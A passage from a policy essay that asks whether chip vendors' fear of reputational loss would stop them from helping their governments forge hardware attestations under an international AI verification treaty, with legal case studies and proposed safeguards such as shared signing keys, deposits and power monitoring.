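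| All Writs Act order | Reasonable help in carrying out another court order | Probably, if its keys are needed | Untested |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders | Yes, for chips | Doubtful |
| Secrecy order | Silence | Yes | No, but it would help to hide one |

A rival state's lawyers could argue that American law probably doesn't let the government order a chip vendor to forge an attestation about which model is running. But the rival would be relying on American courts to enforce that limit against their own government, in a secret case, on behalf of a foreign adversary that isn't present.

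### China's intelligence law

If China were the home state and Huawei the vendor, the United States would face the same problem. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep that work secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for the necessary help. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work faces up to 15 days in detention, or longer if convicted of a crime.

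American officials often cite Article 7 as proof that a Chinese company must do whatever the intelligence services want. Huawei commissioned an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that no Chinese law lets the government order a manufacturer to plant a backdoor. The firm pointed to the words "in accordance with the law" and to Article 8, which protects the legitimate rights of individuals and organizations.

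Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the wording matters little if no court would protect a company that refused. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School thinks foreign critics read too much into Article 7, but he also argues that a state with so much power over companies doesn't need the article. On this view, a Chinese vendor's freedom to refuse depends more on the Communist Party's restraint than on the text of any statute.

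A less famous but more specific Chinese rule has, since September 2021, required companies that make network products to report newly discovered security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the system passes these reports to bodies that work with China's main civilian intelligence agency. The agency could therefore learn about a flaw before the vendor had fixed it, because the vendor had complied with an ordinary regulation.

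American companies sometimes share similar information voluntarily. Bloomberg reported in 2013 that Microsoft told US agencies about flaws in its software before it released the fixes. Officials can use such a warning to protect government computers or to break into foreign ones, so a manager can provide it in good conscience. The home state may need to do little more than ask to get a vendor to delay a fix, which is the quietest form of complicity.

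### Britain's dispute with Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help investigators. That help can include removing encryption the company itself applied. A senior judge has to approve the notice, and the company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists. Notices are for telecommunications operators, including foreign ones. The legal definition of an operator is broad but probably doesn't cover a company that only designs chips, such as Britain's Arm.

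In January 2025 the British government sent Apple a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for a user's online storage on the user's own devices. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, explains that Apple never holds these keys and so can't read the data even when it receives a lawful request. The notice, which newspapers reported within weeks, is said to have covered users worldwide. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain, and it challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about secret surveillance. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a complaint that the campaign group brought with three others in March 2025.

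President Trump and other American officials objected strongly to the notice. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had dropped its demand, but Britain had only narrowed it. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version covered only users in Britain and that Apple went back to the tribunal to fight it. According to *Apple Challenges UK Secrecy Over iCloud Encryption Order* (Levytam, 2026), Apple argued there in September 2026 that the government's refusal to confirm the order prevented meaningful public discussion.

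On November 19, 2026 the tribunal publicly confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, quotes the judges as saying that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew. The government had failed to persuade them that confirming the notice would damage national security. They have not yet considered whether it is lawful. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a hearing on that question is expected in the first half of 2027, and as of late November users outside Britain could still turn the feature on.

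Apple withdrew a feature from a large market rather than secretly weaken it, as the reputation argument would lead one to expect of a global vendor. The withdrawal also warned British users without revealing the notice. A chip vendor might similarly decline to certify any chips for the treaty test, which would lead the rival state to suspect government pressure.

But Apple's most powerful ally was its own government. Britain was a foreign market, and the White House could threaten British interests in return. A vendor that receives a secret order from its home state has no government to protect it in this way, because the foreign government with the most reason to help is the one its home state has ordered it to deceive. Apple also benefited from a leak. Without the newspaper reports, the American government might not have had to take a public position, and the judges could not have said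 that everybody already knew about the order.

### Yahoo and the doubling fine

In 2007 the US government directed Yahoo to hand over foreign users' communications under a temporary law that preceded Section 702. Yahoo thought the directives violated the Constitution, so it refused and fought them in the secret surveillance court, but lost in April 2008. The government then asked the court to fine the company $250,000 a day if it still refused, and to double the fine every week.

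On that schedule, the total after n weeks would be

$1.75 million × (2^n − 1)

This comes to about $26 million after four weeks and $446 million after eight. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal that August.

In the refusal condition's illustrative weak-deterrence case, a vendor expected to lose about $1.2 billion by helping its government. Yahoo's proposed fine would exceed that amount in the tenth week. In the strong-deterrence case, the expected loss was about $207 billion, which the fine would exceed in the seventeenth week. A reputational threat more than 170 times as large would therefore make the vendor hold out only seven weeks longer. In practice, a judge would probably never let a fine grow that large. But a judge can also jail executives for contempt, and that threat doesn't depend on the company's wealth.

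The public didn't learn that Yahoo was the company in the case until 2013, and the threatened fine stayed secret until September 2014. So customers could not reward Yahoo for resisting, or pressure the government, while the outcome was undecided.

Yahoo seems to have been less willing to fight a second time. Reuters reported in 2016 that the company had obeyed a secret order in 2015 to search all its users' incoming email. According to former employees, the chief executive and general counsel did not tell the security team, which found the program within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. The head of security resigned. Yahoo called the article misleading. If the article is accurate, the people who knew most about the risk to customers had no part in the decision. A classified request to a chip vendor might similarly go to one or two executives with security clearances, who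 could not ask the sales department or the board how much business the company might lose.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government didn't need a legal order to threaten Anthropic's business in 2026. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. In the fall of 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

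On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it didn't, he would either compel it under the Defense Production Act or designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later observed that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

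Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts. Anthropic estimated that it could lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

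Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had used two laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled on August 27 that they were unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with its models once they were running on military systems.

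The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation in April. It referred to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's opinions about regulating AI.

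*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority did not require hostile intent and judged the risk by "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

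Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

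If the Washington ruling stands, the government could plausibly use the same law against a chip vendor that refused to change how its products work. The California ruling would be less useful to such a vendor, because it relied on Anthropic's public criticism of the government. A vendor that quietly refused a classified request would have made no public statement for the government to punish.

Secrecy would restrict the government too. Hegseth could announce on social media why he was punishing Anthropic, but an official deceiving a rival state could not explain a punishment without revealing the plan. The official would have to disguise the punishment as something routine, such as a delayed license or a tax inquiry, and sudden hostility toward a treaty's chip vendor might still alert the rival state.

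Anthropic's conduct is also some evidence for the fifth premise, since its managers risked billions of dollars of revenue. But they said that giving up the restrictions would contradict the purpose they founded the company for. A chip vendor's managers would need to be similarly committed to honest certificates, or to expect an even larger loss from foreign customers.

### How Congress rewarded the telephone companies

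After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration asked telephone companies to help the NSA collect communications without the usual court orders. Several agreed after they received letters saying that the president had authorized the program. The New York Times revealed it in December 2005, and customers filed about 40 lawsuits.

FISA allows each victim of illegal surveillance to claim at least $1,000, so if 50 million customers had won (an illustrative number), the companies would have owed at least $50 billion. In July 2008 Congress granted them retroactive immunity by requiring courts to dismiss these lawsuits if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written assurance that the program was lawful. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year.

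The telephone company Qwest had refused to take part. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the NSA had punished it by withholding contracts. His claim is weak evidence, because he made it while defending himself against insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him. Still, executives could see that Congress protected the companies that had helped, and the government gave Qwest no visible reward for insisting on a court order.

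After a vendor is exposed, its home state thus can't make foreign customers come back, but it can cancel the lawsuits and fines that would add to the vendor's losses. Vendors now know this has happened once. A false attestation might lead to fewer lawsuits anyway, because its main victim would be a foreign government.

### Can a vendor fight back?

Still, companies have often resisted their governments in court. Apple, Yahoo and Anthropic have done so, as has Microsoft, which refused in 2013 to hand over emails it stored in Ireland and fought the case as far as the Supreme Court. Microsoft had held out for more than four years when Congress ended the dispute in 2018 by changing the law in the government's favor.

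Governments have also backed down when the commercial harm was public. The United States abandoned the Clipper chip after buyers rejected it, and in 2000 it relaxed its export limits on encryption after American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. After Snowden's leaks, it let companies publish more about the surveillance orders they received. Officials who remember these episodes might hesitate to ask a leading chip company for something that could ruin its foreign business. The home government also has its own reason to protect that business, which brings it tax revenue and influence abroad.

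These cases give the reputation argument some support, but most of the companies fought in public. Apple wrote an open letter to its customers in 2016, and dozens of other technology companies supported it in court. Yahoo had to fight in secret in 2008, without support from customers or allies, and lost. One case doesn't show that companies always lose in secret, and some may have won without the public knowing. But public pressure can't help a company while the dispute is secret, and an order to deceive a rival state would have to stay secret to work.

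A legal order also gives the vendor an excuse if the deception comes out. Its certificates would be no more trustworthy, but buyers would have less reason to switch to another vendor from the same country, which would have to obey the same law. For example, a buyer who might leave Nvidia for AMD after a voluntary deception would gain little by switching if the law had compelled it.

If this reduces the share of business lost in the strong-deterrence case from 50% to 10%, the expected loss falls from $207 billion to $41 billion. If secrecy also reduces the chance of exposure from 50% to 10%, the loss falls to about $8 billion. These changes are illustrative, but together they would lead the vendor to help a government whose rewards and threats are worth $10 billion.

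Because an order offers this protection, a company already willing to help may prefer to receive one. After the 2005 newspaper article, one of the telephone companies worried about supplying call records without being compelled, according to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general that Snowden leaked. The government obtained a court order for the records in 2006, and the collection continued. A rival state that later discovered such an order could not tell from it whether the company had wanted to refuse.

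## Arrangements that would make a vendor's stake count for more

A vendor will refuse to help its government cheat if it expects to lose more from exposure than the government can offer or threaten. This comparison mostly favors the government, because an exposed vendor would probably lose only 5% to 10% of its business and the chance of exposure may be under 10%. But the states that write an AI agreement could raise these numbers, or make the vendor less able to help cheat.

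The examples below use one illustrative vendor. It is worth $1,000 billion, would lose 5% of its business two years after cheating if exposed, and values its government's rewards and threats at $10 billion. It refuses to help its government cheat only if the chance of exposure is above 24%.

### Supervised factories and open designs

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose international supervision of the production of "guarantee processors", small security chips that sit beside AI chips and check or restrict what they do. Representatives of each bloc would stay at the factory, and its machines might need an international body's permission to print any other design. Somebody other than the manufacturer would test every processor. Customers would receive a random mix of finished devices, so a state that had corrupted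 one batch could not simply buy that batch.

Random inspection usually misses altered chips when there are only a handful, and the random mix makes up for that weakness. If ten chips in a million are altered and the home state's data center receives 10,000 of the million at random, it has only about a 10% chance of getting any altered chips.

The main objection is trade secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect intense resistance to joint supervision of the most advanced chips, because Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC owe their lead partly to methods that inspectors would see. They also know of no way to prove that two such chips are identical. Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic, mainly because their inspectors would guard a much simpler chip. Harack and colleagues agree that verification hardware outside the AI chip could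 often be made in older factories, which have fewer secrets.

Supervision can show that a factory followed the design, but the vendor may have put a backdoor in the design itself. Outsiders could look for one if the design were public. Google and the British nonprofit lowRISC started OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia backed Caliptra, an open security block that a company can build into a larger chip. Gloria Z was pessimistic about open designs until companies began to support them, and points out that some are already in products such as Chromebooks.

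Openness also attracts people who look for flaws. One interviewee in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* described a laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open hardware, which is easier to study and has makers who are more willing to fix it. Larger rewards for reporting flaws would help too. In 2025 chip companies rarely paid more than $100,000 for even a critical hardware flaw, far less than a government could offer for the same flaw.

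An open design can still be misleading. The same working paper warns that a vendor might include an open security block as a decoy while something else controls the chip. A weakness can also remain in a published document, as the one in Dual EC did. Aarne and Petrie suggest that engineers from both sides justify every design choice to each other. For Dual EC, this would at least have required someone to explain where the constants came from.

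Better designs that have to be built into the AI chips take years to matter, because the old chips stay in use. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, by the working paper's estimate.

### Employees and dated records

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. The American securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the fines their tips help bring in, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how employees could check their company's declarations without leaking its secrets. The company would load the declarations onto a guarded computer, and employees would read the parts about their own work while representatives of both sides sat where they couldn't see the screen. Inspectors would take away only a hash, which would prove that the employees saw the same declarations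 the inspectors received.

Harack and colleagues doubt that whistleblower programs can be relied on heavily when the stakes are high, because a state can employ only loyal people or keep inspectors away from anyone who saw something. This objection is strongest when few people know the secret. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini each list between 287 and 1,254 contributors, so a forbidden model would have many potential informants, while a false attestation might involve a dozen people at the vendor. Whistleblower protection is therefore more likely to expose the home state's breach than the vendor's part in it.

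Silence about a known flaw is even harder to expose, because outsiders seldom know when the vendor learned of the flaw. A treaty could require vendors to send a neutral body a hash of every flaw report on the day it is written. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the report is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm the date. Harack and colleagues propose using such hashes, called cryptographic commitments, for AI models and data. A vendor could fail to send the hash of a report, but an employee who kept a copy of the report would then have proof of a violation. Based on the earlier guesses, reliable dates could make exposure roughly ten times as likely.

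### Sharing the power to sign

A vendor can issue a false attestation because everyone accepts whatever its root key has signed. Gloria Z considers this trust in the vendor the hardest part of the hardware to accept, thinks relying only on vendors from one country is likely unacceptable, and sees no settled solution. The essay suggests, among other things, spreading trust across more keys. In the simplest version, a chip's certificate would be valid for treaty purposes only if it was signed by both the vendor and a body that both states accept. The body's representatives would watch the chip generate its key in the factory before signing, and the home state would have to corrupt both signers to cheat.

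The body could also publish every certificate in a permanent log, as major web browsers already require of companies that certify websites. If inspectors counted 50,000 chips and the log contained 50,001 certificates, one certificate would belong to a chip that didn't exist. The log would not reveal that a vendor had secretly copied a real chip's key. To prevent such copying, Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, which are circuits that derive a key from random imperfections in the silicon, so nobody has to write the key into the chip or gets a copy to keep.

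*Verifying International Agreements on AI* emphasizes revocation, mainly because a vendor could also abuse its authority to sign firmware updates. Once the states revoke a key, their verifiers reject anything signed with it. Losing trust in this way can badly hurt a company. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, and issued a false certificate for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within weeks. Unlike RSA's customers, DigiNotar's customers had no real choice about leaving, because a few browser makers had decided for them.

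DigiNotar was careless but not complicit, so the case also supports the objection that revocation can ruin a vendor that never meant to cheat. A larger company might suffer less. After Google lost confidence in Symantec, one of the biggest certifiers of websites, it phased out Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates over more than a year so that websites had time to switch. Symantec sold its certificate business in the meantime. States that depend on Nvidia's chips would probably want a similar delay.

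### Chips from both blocs

Aarne and Petrie also propose using two guarantee processors, with each bloc designing and making one to the same specification. Everything passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one is useless unless the other has a matching one. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the pair as long as they didn't expect the blocs to conspire.

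In Aarne and Petrie's example, the second processor raises the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost. The effect on speed is less certain. Ansari points out that the published designs don't address how much an AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through even one such processor.

The pair also needs an enclosure to protect the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Even then, the home state might break in without either vendor's help, so a clean report could be false even if both vendors were honest. Either bloc could also shut down the other's computers by making its own processor give wrong answers.

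The rival state could also check the AI chips' results by rerunning a random sample of the work on chips it trusts. Rounding makes this harder, because the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the result. A computer that keeps three digits gets 100 for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it adds from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so even a chip that no one has tampered with may get a different answer when it repeats the same work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends whole-number arithmetic, fixed rounding rules for division, and a record of every random choice the program makes. It describes exact repetition as feasible for running a finished model.

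### Deposits and purchasing bans

A treaty could also impose a penalty of its own instead of relying on customers. In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler suggested that police officers and other enforcers deposit a bond when they take the job, collect the interest, and lose the bond if they prove corrupt. A chip vendor could similarly put money in escrow with a neutral bank. If E is the deposit, the vendor refuses when

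p × d × (s × V + E) > B + R

For the illustrative vendor, the deposit needed depends heavily on the chance of exposure:

| Chance of exposure | Deposit needed |
|---|---|
| 4.5% (the earlier guess for a false attestation) | $219 billion |
| 10% | $71 billion |
| 20% | $10.5 billion |
| 25% | none |

With a 4.5% chance of losing it, the deposit would have to be impractically large, partly because accusers have to prove that the vendor knew about the cheating. If the vendor lost its deposit whenever anyone proved an attestation false, whoever was to blame, the chance of losing it would rise to about 15%. A deposit of $66 billion would then be enough, which is less than Nvidia's gross profit of about $87 billion for the quarter to October 2026. If the deposit earned 4% in escrow and could have earned 10% elsewhere, the arrangement would cost the vendor about $4 billion a year, which it would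 presumably want the two states to pay.

Such a rule would give vendors a strong reason to guard their keys, but it would take $66 billion from an honest vendor if a spy stole its key. The rival state might fake the evidence, so a neutral panel would have to judge the case, and the money should not go to the rival. False accusations also weaken deterrence. If an honest vendor still had a 5% chance of losing its business and deposit, the deposit in the 20% row would have to be $31 billion instead of $10.5 billion.

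The home state might secretly refund the vendor's deposit. Congress canceled the telephone companies' legal liability after they helped the NSA, and a government that valued a hidden breach at $100 billion could afford to replace a $66 billion deposit. Requiring the home state to make its own deposit would help, because nobody else would refund that one.

Customers could write penalties into their contracts, such as a full refund and the right to cancel if the vendor signs a false attestation. This would cost an honest vendor very little. But the home state's courts might not enforce the penalty, and some of its laws protect companies that obey official orders. Contracts could send disputes to arbitrators in a neutral country, although national courts can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with public policy.

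A group of governments could also agree in advance to stop buying from any vendor that the panel finds complicit, which wouldn't require anyone to lock up money. Nvidia expected national AI systems to bring in roughly a tenth of its revenue in the year to January 2026. If a ban cost the illustrative vendor another 10% of its business, it would refuse to help its government cheat once the chance of exposure reached 8%, instead of 24%.

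But carrying out the punishment would also hurt the governments, since few companies make comparable chips. They might avoid a finding of guilt, like juries that won't convict when the sentence is too harsh. They would be more likely to enforce a ban that covered only new purchases and allowed time to find another supplier.

### A duty not to use vendors

The home state could promise not to involve its vendors in any deception and write the promise into its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires each member to criminalize the acts the convention bans. An AI treaty could require each state to forbid its officials from ordering, paying or asking a vendor to deceive the other side, and to let the vendor challenge any such demand in court.

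If the law removed $6 billion of the $10 billion in rewards and threats, the illustrative vendor would refuse to help once the chance of exposure reached 10%, rather than 24%. A complicit vendor also could no longer use the excuse that it had no choice, which might make customers less forgiving. Passing the law would cost almost nothing, though it might take years to negotiate.

A law about chip vendors may not be enough, because a state willing to break a treaty may also ignore its own law. After 2001 the American government asked telephone companies for help without the court orders that the law normally required, and China's courts would be unlikely to protect a vendor from the Communist Party. Exceptions could also weaken such a law. American law has restricted the use of American journalists as intelligence agents since 1996, but the president can waive the restriction in writing, and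 it doesn't prevent journalists from cooperating voluntarily. If a law about chip vendors had the same exceptions, the president could waive it, and a chief executive could still choose to help out of patriotism.

The treaty could also let a vendor stop certifying chips at any time without giving a reason. A vendor under secret pressure could then withdraw, as Apple did with its encrypted storage in Britain, and the rival state would know to be careful. The home state could still order the vendor to keep certifying, but somebody could reveal that secret order too.

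### Measurements that don't rely on the vendor

Some checks don't use the vendor's certificates. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras, if governments let them in. Other checks use sensors outside the chips to measure electricity use or the data passing between machines.

Suppose a data center has 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and power meters show them all working for 30 days. That is 720,000 chip-hours. The operator declares a training run of 9 × 10^23 operations. If the chips worked at 50% of their top speed, the run took 500,000 chip-hours, and the other 220,000 are unexplained. If they worked at 35%, it took about 714,000, and only about 6,000 are unexplained. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, AI chips can run at under 1% to around 90% of their top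 speed, so whether inspectors find a large gap depends on their estimate of this figure.

A complicit vendor could interfere even here by understating its chips' top speed, which would make a declared run seem to need more hours than it did. The working paper suggests checking the speed of new chips by comparing them with familiar ones or by measuring the electromagnetic signals they give off.

Small errors also matter, because 1% of the capacity of 10,000 GPUs could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in about 100 days, by Gloria Z's calculation. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready only for coarse detection and found no published study of how often it raises false alarms. Software that also uses other signals has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

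Network measurements contain more information, but a single sensor between two servers could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to record random samples. The newest enclaves also encrypt the traffic between GPUs, and a sensor outside the chip can't read it without the keys. States may therefore have to choose, for at least some of the work, between the vendor's protection and an independent check.

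Harack and colleagues describe a method that could detect whether State A has shown State B a tamer model than the one it uses, which can't be done with power meters. Network hardware that both states have inspected would record hashes of the model State A deploys and of some of the questions it receives and the answers it gives. State A would later bring the model to a neutral data center that both states guard. If the hashes matched and the model gave the same answers to the same questions, State B could run its secret test there. But State A would have to take its most valuable model outside its own buildings, and Harack and colleagues know of no civilian AI data center that could withstand a serious attack by a capable state.

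They think that sensors and other hardware outside the chip might take as little as several months to develop and install. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says precise measurement could require millions of devices and new methods of analysis. Several months seems plausible for a first working version but not for a system that covers every large data center. Security features inside the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for them to become common enough to matter.

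### Whether reputation still adds anything

Once independent checks exist, a cheating home state has to get past them as well as the enclave. The table shows how much suspicion remains after a clean result if the rival state initially put the chance of cheating at 30%. It assumes that the home state needs the vendor's help to defeat the enclave, and that the vendor's decision doesn't affect whether the independent check works.

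| Chance that the independent check misses cheating | If the vendor always helps | If the vendor helps half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 30% | 17.6% |
| 30% | 11.4% | 6.0% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

A vendor that refuses half the time roughly halves the remaining suspicion in every row. With a mediocre check, the drop from 11.4% to 6.0% might decide whether the rival state signs the agreement. Few governments would care about the drop from 0.4% to 0.2% that it produces with an excellent check.

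A mediocre check also makes the vendor more likely to refuse. If measurements contradicted an attestation, investigators would know where to look. Suppose this raised the chance that somebody finds a false attestation and publishes the finding from 15% to 70%. The chance of exposure would then rise from 4.5% to 21%. That is slightly below the 24% at which the illustrative vendor refuses, but well above the 8% at which it would refuse with a purchasing ban.

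If the measurements became good enough to rely on alone, the states could leave the vendor's certificates out of the agreement. The home state would then have less reason to ask the vendor for a false certificate, and a rival state would have less reason to accuse the vendor of signing one.
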